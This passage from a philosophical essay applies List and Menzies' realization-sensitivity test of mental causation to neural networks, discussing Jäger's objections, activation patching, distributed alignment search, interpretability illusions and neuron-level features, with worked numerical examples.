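Both versions so far allow a realizer to take N's place even if no mechanism would have produced it. A stricter version excludes such realizers. Suppose earlier activity in the monkey's brain fixes the goal and the firing rate, and random noise fixes the timing of the spikes. If the noise had been different, another pattern with the same rate would have occurred, so that alternative counts. Now suppose the experimenter silences the recorded cells with an electrode. Unless other cells take over, nothing realizes the intention and the monkey does not reach. N and M then both pass the absence condition.

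An advantage of this version is that its results depend on facts one can check by examining the brain or the box. It also suits someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular component failed. But Jäger's box is still a counterexample, because nothing would have supplied another red disk and so crimson passes the test.

An alternative realizer that would take over if the actual one were absent resembles a back-up cause, such as the second of the two assassins. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, mostly sets back-up causes aside, but says that a cause with a back-up still makes a difference if one controls for the other potential causes. For example, if the second assassin's gun is jammed, whether the victim lives depends on the first shot.

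If we treat realizers the same way, we should block every other pattern that could realize the intention and then remove N. The monkey then does not reach, so N counts as a cause even in a brain with many back-ups. But the analogy is imperfect, because jamming the second gun doesn't change the first shot, and the two shots remain separate events. Blocking all the other realizers and removing N also removes the intention, so this experiment can't show whether the reach depended on the intention or on the exact pattern.

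In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, Woodward (2008) discusses the exclusion argument from a broadly interventionist point of view. Kertész reads him as allowing both the higher-level property and its realizer to be causes, even if the higher-level property gives the better explanation. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward (2014) traces his differences with Menzies partly to different assumptions about the semantics of counterfactuals. The three versions of the test also differ in these assumptions, so "if N had been absent" can mean different things in them even when every fact about the monkey is the same.

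### How far the innermost sphere reaches

Jäger's other objection is to the presence condition. Under weak centring, this condition covers every world in the innermost sphere, so whether it holds depends on how many worlds the sphere contains.

Suppose that you wave for a taxi. One candidate cause is your intention to wave for a taxi. Another is your broader intention to wave, which you would also have had if you had meant to greet a friend. Jäger draws three diagrams of the worlds around the actual one and changes only the size of the innermost sphere:

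- In the smallest version, you wave for a taxi in every world of the sphere. Both intentions are causes.
- A larger sphere also includes worlds where you intend to wave at a friend or at a passing aeroplane. The broader intention now fails the presence condition, and only the intention to wave for a taxi is a cause.
- A still larger sphere includes worlds where you intend to wave for a taxi but a sudden weakness stops you, or a friend distracts you. Neither intention is a cause, and only something more specific could be.

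The size of the sphere also determines whether a property excludes its realizer. Suppose that M and N both pass. Because M is multiply realizable, there is some world with M but without N. Enlarging the innermost sphere to include that world leaves only one of them as a cause. If B is absent there, M fails the presence condition and N remains a cause; if B is present, N fails the absence condition and M remains a cause. Jäger concludes that List and Menzies have not shown that a property and its realizer ever cause the same effect, since the sphere may always be large enough to prevent it.

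Jäger then looks for something that could fix the size. Our intuitive judgments of similarity can't, because Lewis, List and Menzies agree that the ranking of worlds sometimes departs from them. Ordinary use of "if" might, but he argues that it supports strong centring. Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth refuses to pay, because the cable is brittle, the bulb is loose and the fuse is unstable, so the light could easily have stayed off. Nobody would side with Beth, because the conditional is true if Anna flicked the switch and the light came on.

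Jäger also rejects List and Menzies' two independent arguments for weak centring. Following Lewis, he replies to the first that there may be no worlds that differ from the actual one only in respects that don't count. He replies to the second, the argument about sugar and castor oil, that someone who tastes sweet tea and then learns that it contains both does have reason to accept that tea with both would taste sweet.

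The bet is good evidence about how people use conditionals, but weaker evidence about causes, because a bet is about what happens on one occasion, whereas the presence condition is meant to rule out causes that are too general. List and Menzies could concede the ordinary "if" to Lewis and treat their own conditional as a technical one, but they would still have to say how large the sphere is.

### "Required" and "enough"

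Jäger develops his own account from Yablo's, and it does not need a sphere of several worlds. He replaces both of List and Menzies' conditions with new ones stated for events. One event necessitates another if the first cannot occur without the second. For example, a disk's being crimson necessitates its being red.

- An event x is *required* for y if, for every event z that x necessitates, y would not have occurred if z had occurred without x. (This leaves out any z that is "badly disjunctive", which means roughly an artificial either-or.)
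- An event x is *enough* for y if no other event that necessitates x is required for y.

A cause must be both required and enough for its effect. Being crimson is not required for the peck, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the disk had been red without being crimson. This holds even for the box with the blue disk, because we are supposing that the disk is another shade of red, whatever the box contains. Being coloured is not enough, because something more specific, being red, is required.

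The exception for artificial events answers a problem that Matthew McGrath found in Yablo's version. Suppose the pigeon also pecks at anything with a worm on it. A red disk necessarily has the property of being red or having a worm. If a disk had that property without being red, it would have a worm, and the pigeon would peck. Without the exception, then, red would not count as required for the pecking. McGrath worried that such an exception would also rule out pain, if pain is just a long disjunction of brain states. Jäger replies that pain is no less natural a property than the detailed neural states that realize it, so it isn't the kind of disjunction the exception excludes.

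With these definitions the exclusion principle becomes true. Suppose N necessitates M, the two are distinct, and both cause B. Since M is a cause, it is enough for B, so no other event that necessitates M is required for B. N is such an event, so it is not required and therefore not a cause, which contradicts the supposition. The proof works because the definition of "enough" already rules out a required realizer. The principle doesn't give Kim the conclusion he wanted, however, because it doesn't always exclude the higher-level event. In the pigeon's case, it still excludes crimson.

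List and Menzies's account differs from Jäger's on realization-sensitive causes. In Weslake's phone example, List and Menzies count both the intention to dial and its neural pattern as causes of the shaking hand. On Jäger's account, if nothing else would have made the hand shake, the pattern is required, so the intention is not enough and is therefore not a cause.

Jäger's causes are therefore very detailed. Even the disk's being red is not enough for the peck, because the pigeon must also be able to move, the light must be sufficient, and the disk must be within reach. A cause in his sense is a long conjunction of everything the effect needed, and one has to pick out the familiar parts from it. He also has to distinguish good disjunctions from bad ones, and he stays largely neutral on how, so his account leaves a choice open too, though perhaps an easier one than choosing the size of a sphere.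 His test also still depends on similarity. The supposition "M without N" guarantees that another realizer is present, but which one it is depends on the ranking of worlds.

### What a discipline can settle

List and Menzies accept that something outside their formal theory has to determine the innermost sphere. They say that the context determines it, and that in science the discipline does. They rely on Woodward's work on sensitivity, which concerns how far a causal claim would still hold if the background conditions were different. Woodward takes two of his examples from Lewis. Shooting someone at point-blank range with a large-calibre bullet would kill them in nearly any circumstances, so the causal relation is insensitive. The relation between Lewis's letter of recommendation and a descendant's death is highly sensitive.

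In both examples the effect would not have occurred without the cause. They differ in how easily the cause could have occurred without the effect, and Woodward thinks this matters more to people when they judge causes. He also gives an example in which the cause is an absence. It sounds odd to say that he wrote his essay because no meteor hit him, since there are many ways he could have escaped a meteor and still not written it. If a meteor had killed him, it would sound normal to say that the meteor caused the essay to go unwritten.

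Not every possible change counts against a causal claim. Woodward lists several things that make a change seem small or far-fetched:

- Some changes have a natural measure. If a driver skids on ice at 60 miles per hour, a skid at 55 is closer to what happened than one at 30.
- Common conditions matter more than rare ones. If a gene produces a trait only when the embryo develops between 15 and 18 °C, the relation is sensitive, especially if other temperatures are common.
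- Adding something usually seems a bigger change than taking something away. A steel barrier would stop a rock from breaking a bottle, but this does not make the throw's relation to the breakage sensitive.
- Disciplines have their own standards. Economists want their generalizations to hold when people's information or relative costs change, and they don't mind if brain surgery would disrupt them.

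List and Menzies extend this to realizers. They suggest that special sciences such as psychology typically require a causal relation to hold even when its higher-level properties are physically realized in different ways. If so, other realizers belong in the innermost sphere, and N fails whenever M passes. The closest-alternative test then gives the same result as the test that counts every relevant alternative, provided the relevant alternatives are exactly those in the innermost sphere.

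Kertész calls part of this reasoning a non sequitur. He argues that a higher-level relation may hold in many situations even if the situation closest to the actual one in which N is absent contains no other realizer. Whether it contains one depends on how similar the realizers are to one another. This objection is good if similarity to N determines the ranking, but not if the discipline does, because the discipline can place other realizers in the innermost sphere. But then psychologists' requirements for M also determine whether N is a cause. A neuroscientist who compares N with silence uses a different ranking, on which N may well pass. The psychologists and the neuroscientist can each be right about their own comparison, and List and Menzies' results on exclusion don't apply, since those results assume one ranking for both M and N.

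The step from background conditions to realizers also needs more support than Woodward's examples provide. He defines sensitivity in terms of conditions distinct from the cause, and a realizer of the cause is hardly distinct from it. As Kertész notes, a relation may be robust to any change of realizer and still break down when the surroundings change slightly. Economics is also an awkward example for List and Menzies, because an agent's beliefs and preferences presumably have neural realizers, yet economists ignore abnormal changes to the brain. It seems more accurate to say that a special science requires invariance under the ordinary variation among realizers, and that how much variation is ordinary is an empirical question.

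Woodward sensibly answers the worry that all this is subjective by noting that people who disagree about whether a steel barrier is a large departure from what happened can still agree that the bottle would survive behind one. Similarly, a researcher can list the alternative realizers and report what happened with each. Two people who choose different spheres can then see exactly where they disagree, although this does not answer Jäger's demand for a principle that fixes the sphere.

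### Three verdicts on one reach

The choice of which alternative realizers count can change the test's verdict. Suppose that pattern N realizes a monkey's intention to reach, and the monkey reaches. Two other patterns could have realized the same intention. One differs from N by a millisecond and would also have moved the arm. The other differs much more, and its spikes would have come too late to move it. The brain would not have produced either pattern on this occasion, because without N the cells would have stayed silent. Without the intention, the monkey would not have reached.

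For the closest-alternative version, we assume that similarity between firing patterns determines the ranking and that the late pattern lies outside the innermost sphere. For the version that uses every relevant alternative, we assume that both other patterns are relevant. M and N both fail this second version, but a property between them passes, which is having the intention realized by a pattern that comes early enough. Jäger's account picks out the same property, apart from background conditions.

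| Version of the test | What takes N's place | Is the intention a cause? | Is the exact pattern a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest alternative | The pattern one millisecond different | Yes | No, the monkey still reaches |
| Every relevant alternative | Both other patterns, and silence | No, the late pattern fails to move the arm | No, the nearby pattern moves the arm |
| Only what a mechanism would supply | Silence | Yes | Yes |

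## How to run the test on a network

An experimenter running the test on a neural network has to choose which alternative realizers count, as in the monkey example, and also has to specify which numbers inside the network amount to having M. This second step was easy in the pigeon example because anyone can see which disks are red.

Researchers ran the network studies discussed here for other purposes, mainly to find out what a network represents and where. None of the studies applies List and Menzies' conditions by name, so treating them as tests of those conditions requires an inference. It is a small inference, because the researchers replaced part of a network's activity and recorded whether the answer changed.

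### Interchange interventions

The main tool is the interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and records the activations. The experimenter then reruns the base input with part of the network set to the value it had on the source input, and lets the rest of the computation run.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use sentence openings such as "The keys near the cabinet", which a language model should continue with "are" rather than "is". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is". Suppose the experimenter replaces one layer's activations at the position of "keys" with those that "key" produces in the same sentence. If "is" now gets the higher logit, the model's answer depended on some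 difference between the two sets of activations.

This kind of intervention suits the counterfactuals in the test. It leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so there is no backtracking, and the source input determines what replaces the original pattern. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that the intervention sets variables only to values they take on actual inputs.

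The experimenter can copy the whole state at a position or only its score along one direction. In the second case the new state is

h′ = h_base + (p_source − p_base) d,

where d is the direction, with length 1, and each p is a state's score along it. Take the French direction in the two-neuron layer, which weights the activations by 0.6 and 0.8. A base state of (5, 0) has a score of 3. If the source has a score of 0, the new state is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Its score is 0, as intended. But in many networks a neuron's activation can't be negative, and then no input would ever produce this state, even though the copied score came from a real input.

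### The procedure

With these tools, the test has seven steps.

1. Name M and B. For the sentence about the keys, M could be the subject's being plural, as represented at the position of "keys" in a given layer, and B the higher logit for "are". It is better to define B by logits than by the word the model prints, because models often pick that word partly at random and List and Menzies' results hold only for deterministic systems.
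2. Fix the map from activations to M. This is a rule, such as a threshold on the score along a direction, that sorts every possible state at that position into those that realize M and those that don't. The rule thereby fixes the realizers.
3. Choose the admissible alternatives. The three versions of the test give different lists. The easiest list to defend contains the states that other inputs of the same form produce, such as other nouns in the same sentence.
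4. Test presence. Run the network on the admissible inputs that have M, and check that B occurs every time.
5. Test absence. Replace the state at the chosen position with one from an input without M, such as "key", and check that B disappears.
6. Swap realizers. Replace the state with a different one that also realizes M, such as the state that "dogs" produces, and check whether B remains. Unlike in step 4, the rest of the run starts out exactly as it was for "keys".
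7. Report the share of swaps in which B remained, along with the number of swaps, how the alternatives were chosen, and the results for presence and absence.

Liu and Chen's sentences draw on 47 pairs of singular and plural nouns, so each plural has 46 possible replacements. Suppose the model still prefers "are" in 45 of the 46 swaps, or 98%. On List and Menzies' definition, even one success among the closest alternatives makes the relation realization-insensitive, so the exact state for "keys" is not a difference-making cause. But if the one failed swap lies in the innermost sphere, M fails the presence condition, and strictly speaking neither M nor its realizer caused the answer.

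Few experimenters would accept that conclusion based on one noun in 46. The share of successful swaps extends a deterministic, all-or-nothing test into a graded one, and nothing in List and Menzies' paper determines how high the share must be. The share also depends on the sample, since a list of nouns much like "keys" may give a higher share than a varied one. Anyone who wants a threshold should choose it before making the swaps.

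A high share means little unless M has already passed the absence test. If the experimenter copies something that later layers ignore, B will remain in every swap. The same problem affects interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure in such studies. To calculate it, researchers write down an algorithm that they think the network follows, and count how often the network's answer after an intervention matches the algorithm's answer after the corresponding intervention. Suppose M determines the answer and has the same value in base and source for half the pairs. An experimenter who copies an ignored direction will score 50%, because the network's answer stays the same in every pair, and in half of them it should. Researchers should report results separately for the two kinds of pairs, because pairs in which M changes test the absence condition, while pairs in which M stays the same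 test realizer swaps.

The experimenter can also copy too much. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying every position of a layer has exactly the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole input. This shows only how the network treats a different sentence. To learn about one realizer, the experimenter must leave most of the base run in place, which risks combining values that never occur together.

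### States and mechanisms

Step 6 keeps the weights the same and replaces the pattern of activations that realizes M with a different pattern that also realizes M. The result is evidence about whether this network, as trained, would have given the same answer in another state that realizes M.

A network with different weights might also detect plural subjects and use the result to choose the verb. The realizers are then circuits, or whole sets of weights, and no intervention during a single run can swap them. The experimenter has to train or construct a second network and show that M is present there too.

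The two questions can have different answers. A network might detect plurals with a single neuron whose activation must lie in a narrow range, so that most changes to its state would remove the effect, even though many other networks detect plurals using other neurons. Or a network might tolerate great variation in its states although hardly any other mechanism could do the task. For the cause of one particular answer, alternative states of the same network usually matter more, because a network with different weights differs from the actual one in billions of numbers and so belongs to a distant world on most rankings of possible worlds by similarity.

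### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which one can work out every swap. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. An obvious algorithm is to check whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two results.

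The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Its neurons apply the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. The same holds for h₃ and h₄ and the second pair. Write s for h₁ + h₂ and t for h₃ + h₄. The second layer computes ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t, and the output weights for these are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The first two values add up to the distance between s and t, so the output is

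y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t)).

An output of 0 means "1" (same relation), and a positive output means "0" (different relations). The last two weights have to be negative because, if they were positive, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98 when the correct output is 0.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0. The first pair differ and the second pair match, so (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0), t is 0, y is 0.01 and the answer is "0". Let M be the condition that the first two inputs differ, which corresponds under the map to h₁ ≠ h₂. Let N be the exact state (1, 0), and let B be the answer "0". We keep the second pair fixed because if t were 1, M would lead to the opposite answer.

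Inputs can produce only two realizers of M, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both give s = 1 and y = 0.01, so M meets the presence condition. The only state without M that inputs can produce is (0, 0), which gives y = 0, so M also meets the absence condition. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1), the only possible swap, doesn't change the answer or any activation in the second layer, since that layer depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum. The exact state therefore seems superfluous here, as the target's exact shade, crimson, does in the pigeon example.

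Applied literally, however, the test counts the exact state N, (1, 0), as a cause alongside M. The distance from (1, 0) to (0, 0) is 1, and to (0, 1) it is √2, or about 1.41. Among the states that inputs produce, the closest alternative to N is therefore (0, 0), where M is absent. None of the closest worlds without N contains M, so the relation counts as sensitive by default. Measuring similarity by the inputs gives the same result, because changing either of the first two inputs makes them equal, while reaching (0, 1) requires changing both.

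This network has the same structure as Jäger's box with one crimson and one blue disk. Applied literally, the test gives the result "sensitive" because of which states lie near one another, and that result is misleading about what the later layers respond to. An experimenter who reported only the literal result would hide the fact that every available swap had kept the effect.

The verdict also reverses if the test allows states that no input produces. The state (0.9, 0) is much closer to (1, 0) than (0, 0) is. Under the map, it is still a case of M, and it gives y = 0.009, so the answer is still "0". The same is true of every state close enough to (1, 0), so the relation is now insensitive, although the network has not changed.

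### Exact transformation

Geiger and colleagues use the example to illustrate a stricter relation between an algorithm and a network, which they call exact transformation and which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. Let L be the low-level system, here the network, and H the high-level one, here the algorithm. One map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The transformation is exact if

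τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, one can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The outcome must be the same either way.

In the small network, s and t can each be only 0 or 1, so four cases cover every interchange intervention on the first layer. When s and t are equal, y is 0, and when they differ, y is 0.01. The algorithm gives the matching answer in all four cases.

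List and Menzies' test requires much less than an exact transformation does. It covers one property, one effect and the worlds closest to one actual situation, whereas an exact transformation requires agreement on every variable in the algorithm, including the intermediate ones, after every allowed intervention. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a related distinction between an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs and one whose steps match the network's internal steps.

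Exact transformation has a useful consequence for realizer swaps. Suppose that interventions i and j put two different realizers of M into the network, so that both correspond to the same intervention on the algorithm. Then ω(i) = ω(j), and

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

If the algorithm's variables determine whether B occurs, B occurs after both interventions or after neither. So if M leads to B in the algorithm, B still occurs after every admitted swap. But the relation between M and B can still be sensitive in List and Menzies' sense. The small network satisfies exact transformation, yet the relation is sensitive under the literal test because the nearest alternative state lacks M. Insensitivity doesn't imply exact transformation either, since a relation is insensitive if B still occurs in just one alternative state, and that doesn't test the rest of the algorithm.

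The agreement also depends on which interventions are allowed. The table shows what happens in the small network when an experimenter sets its first two neurons to different states.

| State (h₁, h₂) | Does any input produce it? | First pair, by the map | y when t = 0 | y when t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | Same | 0 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | Yes | Different | 0.01 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | Different | 0.01 | 0 |
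| (1, 1) | No | Same | 0.02, should be 0 | 0, should be positive |
| (200, 0) | No | Different | 2 | 0.01, should be 0 |

The map labels (1, 1) "same" because the two activations are equal, but the later layers receive a sum of 2 and treat the pair as different. With the state (200, 0), the algorithm is correct when the two members of the second pair match, but when they differ, it fails once s exceeds 199. Geiger and colleagues avoid these failures by restricting this kind of abstraction to interventions that reflect states the network actually reaches on its inputs. The algorithm describes the network correctly only over those states.

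### States that no input produces

In a large network, it is harder to stay within the states that inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can push a network out of them. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r, and an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point. Both points are natural, but the combined point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in real networks and found them with all three of the common intervention methods they tested.

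Some departures are harmless, such as moving the state along a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer under the intervention.

One of their examples has four activations that feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "A" if the units' total is above zero. To turn an input of class B into one of class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes. The network then answers "A" for both kinds of class-B input in the example. For one kind, the total becomes 0.25 through a unit that some natural class-A inputs also use. For the other, it becomes 0.5, entirely through a unit that no natural input activates. The experimenter can't tell from the answers that the second result reveals nothing about how the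 network normally recognizes an A, because both answers are the same. In an extended version of the example, the second intervention yields "A" in some contexts and a third answer, "C", in others where the network would not normally give it.

A realizer swap can go wrong in the same way. The effect may disappear because the later layers never normally receive the new state, even though they would have responded alike to any ordinary realizer of M. Or the effect may remain, but through a pathway that the network does not otherwise use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the network's usual states is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only realizers that inputs produce, a swap that creates some other state is not evidence for or against it. Copying the whole state at one position is safer than copying part of it, because some input did produce that whole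 state there, although its combination with the states at other positions may still be new.

### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

The risk is greater when researchers train the intervention itself. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they keep the network's weights fixed and train one or more directions so that copying the values along them from source to base changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this training can find a direction the network does not use.

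Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input unchanged. From an input x it computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third transmits the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7. Copying the first activation alone gives (7, 0, 3) and an output of 3, and copying the second alone changes nothing. But copying the score along the direction halfway between the first and second axes gives (5, 2, 3) and an output of 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as copying the third activation. Copying along this direction uses the difference between the two inputs' first activations to change the second activation, which is normally 0.

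Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John then gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They copied activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. They looked for a direction at the last token in both an MLP layer and the residual stream. The MLP layer was a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. It has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP layer's activity have no effect on anything later.

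| What they copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

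A loss of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. Copying only the direction in the MLP layer removes nearly half of the preference, although copying the whole layer slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect vanishes when the experimenters remove the part of it that later layers ignore, whereas the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal. This check is worth making before crediting a direction with an effect. Without it, the MLP layer's supposed representation of the order of the names would appear to make a substantial difference to the answer.

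In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations also fit the definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The simple example leaves room for the objection, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

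Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a reference point that does not depend on this dispute: the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. If copying one part moves the answer by 3 units and copying the whole state moves it by 1, copying the remainder must move it back by 2. The part's larger effect therefore does not show that it isolates M more cleanly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole input's effect. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 overshoots, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

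Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often trained interventions exploit them. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test sentences, and Liu and Chen then disabled them to see which interventions depended on them. When they trained DAS on a task about choosing "he" or "she" with easily visible pathways present, between 81% and 100% of its successes went through the planted pathways. On that task, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying these successes in every model, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did.

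A check further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the ranges they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range, and none of the successes from whole-state copying did. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal and found such dependence in about 30% of the method's remaining successes on subject–verb agreement. These results are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range. In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of such cases, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

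These findings are a reason to swap whole states taken from natural inputs in the procedure above. An experimenter who has to use a trained direction should report its effect next to that of the whole state.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The map in step 2 can mislead even if every intervention uses natural states. If an experimenter defines M as being in any state that leads to the answer "are", M automatically passes the presence and absence tests, and every realizer swap keeps the effect. The perfect score gives no information about how the network works, because the definition of M already contains B. A sufficiently flexible map trained to predict the effects of interventions can come close to this one without the experimenter intending it.

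Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
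- The network is large enough, and arranged suitably, for the algorithm's variables to be assigned to its layers in order.

Such a result should hold because an unrestricted map can do the computing itself, with the network only supplying its inputs and carrying out its result. Different inputs produce different states, so a state identifies its input, and the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from it. After an intervention on that variable, the map has to translate back into a state of the network. Some state leads to each output, so the map can return one that produces the output the algorithm requires.

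Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, again using the task with two names. A flexible non-linear map reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, accuracy with the most flexible map was near perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Accuracy with linear maps, which amount to choosing directions, followed the model's own performance more closely. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also do part of the task itself.

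When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model represents their order in general. In a small network trained on the two-pair task, flexible maps also could not get far above 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object, although the theorem covers that algorithm too.

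Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that the network implements each of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map allows an experimenter to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. People usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. Geiger and colleagues think this may partly justify using linear maps, though they expect some networks to need nonlinear ones. In an earlier study of a network trained on the two-pair task, Geiger, Icard and others found no grouping of individual neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating a layer's activation space.

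Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that shows how broadly a permissive map can define an intervention. The circuit checks whether the first pair match and stores the result, but never uses it. It computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. With a suitable map, this circuit still implements the algorithm that compares the two pairs. But changing the stored result has no effect, so to make the circuit behave as if the first pair were different, an experimenter has to rewrite the function that computes the final answer. The stored result therefore fails the absence condition in a test that only allows replacing states.

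The experimenter should fit the map to a property of the inputs, such as whether the noun is plural, not to the effects of interventions. The map should stay fixed during the swaps, and the swaps should use nouns that weren't used to fit it. If the map was trained on interventions anyway, the experimenter can train a second map in the same way on a network with random weights. Any accuracy this second map reaches can't come from anything the network learned.

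## Other neurons and token positions in the same network

Researchers usually describe what carries a feature by naming a neuron, a larger component or a token position, rather than by listing exact activations. Many exact states fit such a description, so it can pass the test where every exact state fails. Suppose a model answers in French whenever one neuron's activation is above 3, and on a certain input the activation is 5. "Exactly 5" fails the absence condition, because the model would also have answered in French at 5.1. "Above 3 in this neuron" passes if the answer changes whenever the activation drops to 3 or below. But if another neuron would then make the model answer in French, this description fails too, and only the feature remains as a cause.

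### One neuron or many

Early evidence suggested that single neurons were the wrong place to look for features. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and many neurons in language models fired on inputs with nothing obvious in common. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores each feature in a combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this explanation in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, separate models that represent a layer's activations using a much larger set of directions, few of them active at once.

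In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata had helped find the circuit used to introduce the idea, in which a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now holds that no later neuron uses this combination. If so, changing the combination would have had no effect downstream, so it was never a realizer that mattered.

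Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and the audits count the two sides separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

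These figures concern how many jobs a neuron has, but the test depends on how many neurons can do a given job. Many neurons could share the same job even if each had only one. So even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a feature might have one possible carrier or hundreds.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read off what each neuron contributes to a model's output, then switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one could understand them individually even though no single one was essential.

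In such a case, the activity of a single neuron fails the absence condition, because the model still gives the right answer without it. The representation of the fact can pass. If it does, and if losing one neuron counts as the smallest change, its relation to the answer is realization-insensitive on the closest-alternative version of the test. Whether it also passes the version that uses every relevant alternative depends on whether the fact is still represented after the larger changes that do destroy the answer.

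One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows why a neuron's activity may not be a realizer. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the model's output both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. A realizer has to guarantee the property it realizes, but this neuron's activity doesn't guarantee that the model has recognized the program or that it has recognized the Gospel writer. A realizer of either feature must therefore include more of the network's state. The neuron's activity might be enough to realize the coarser feature "the next word is John".

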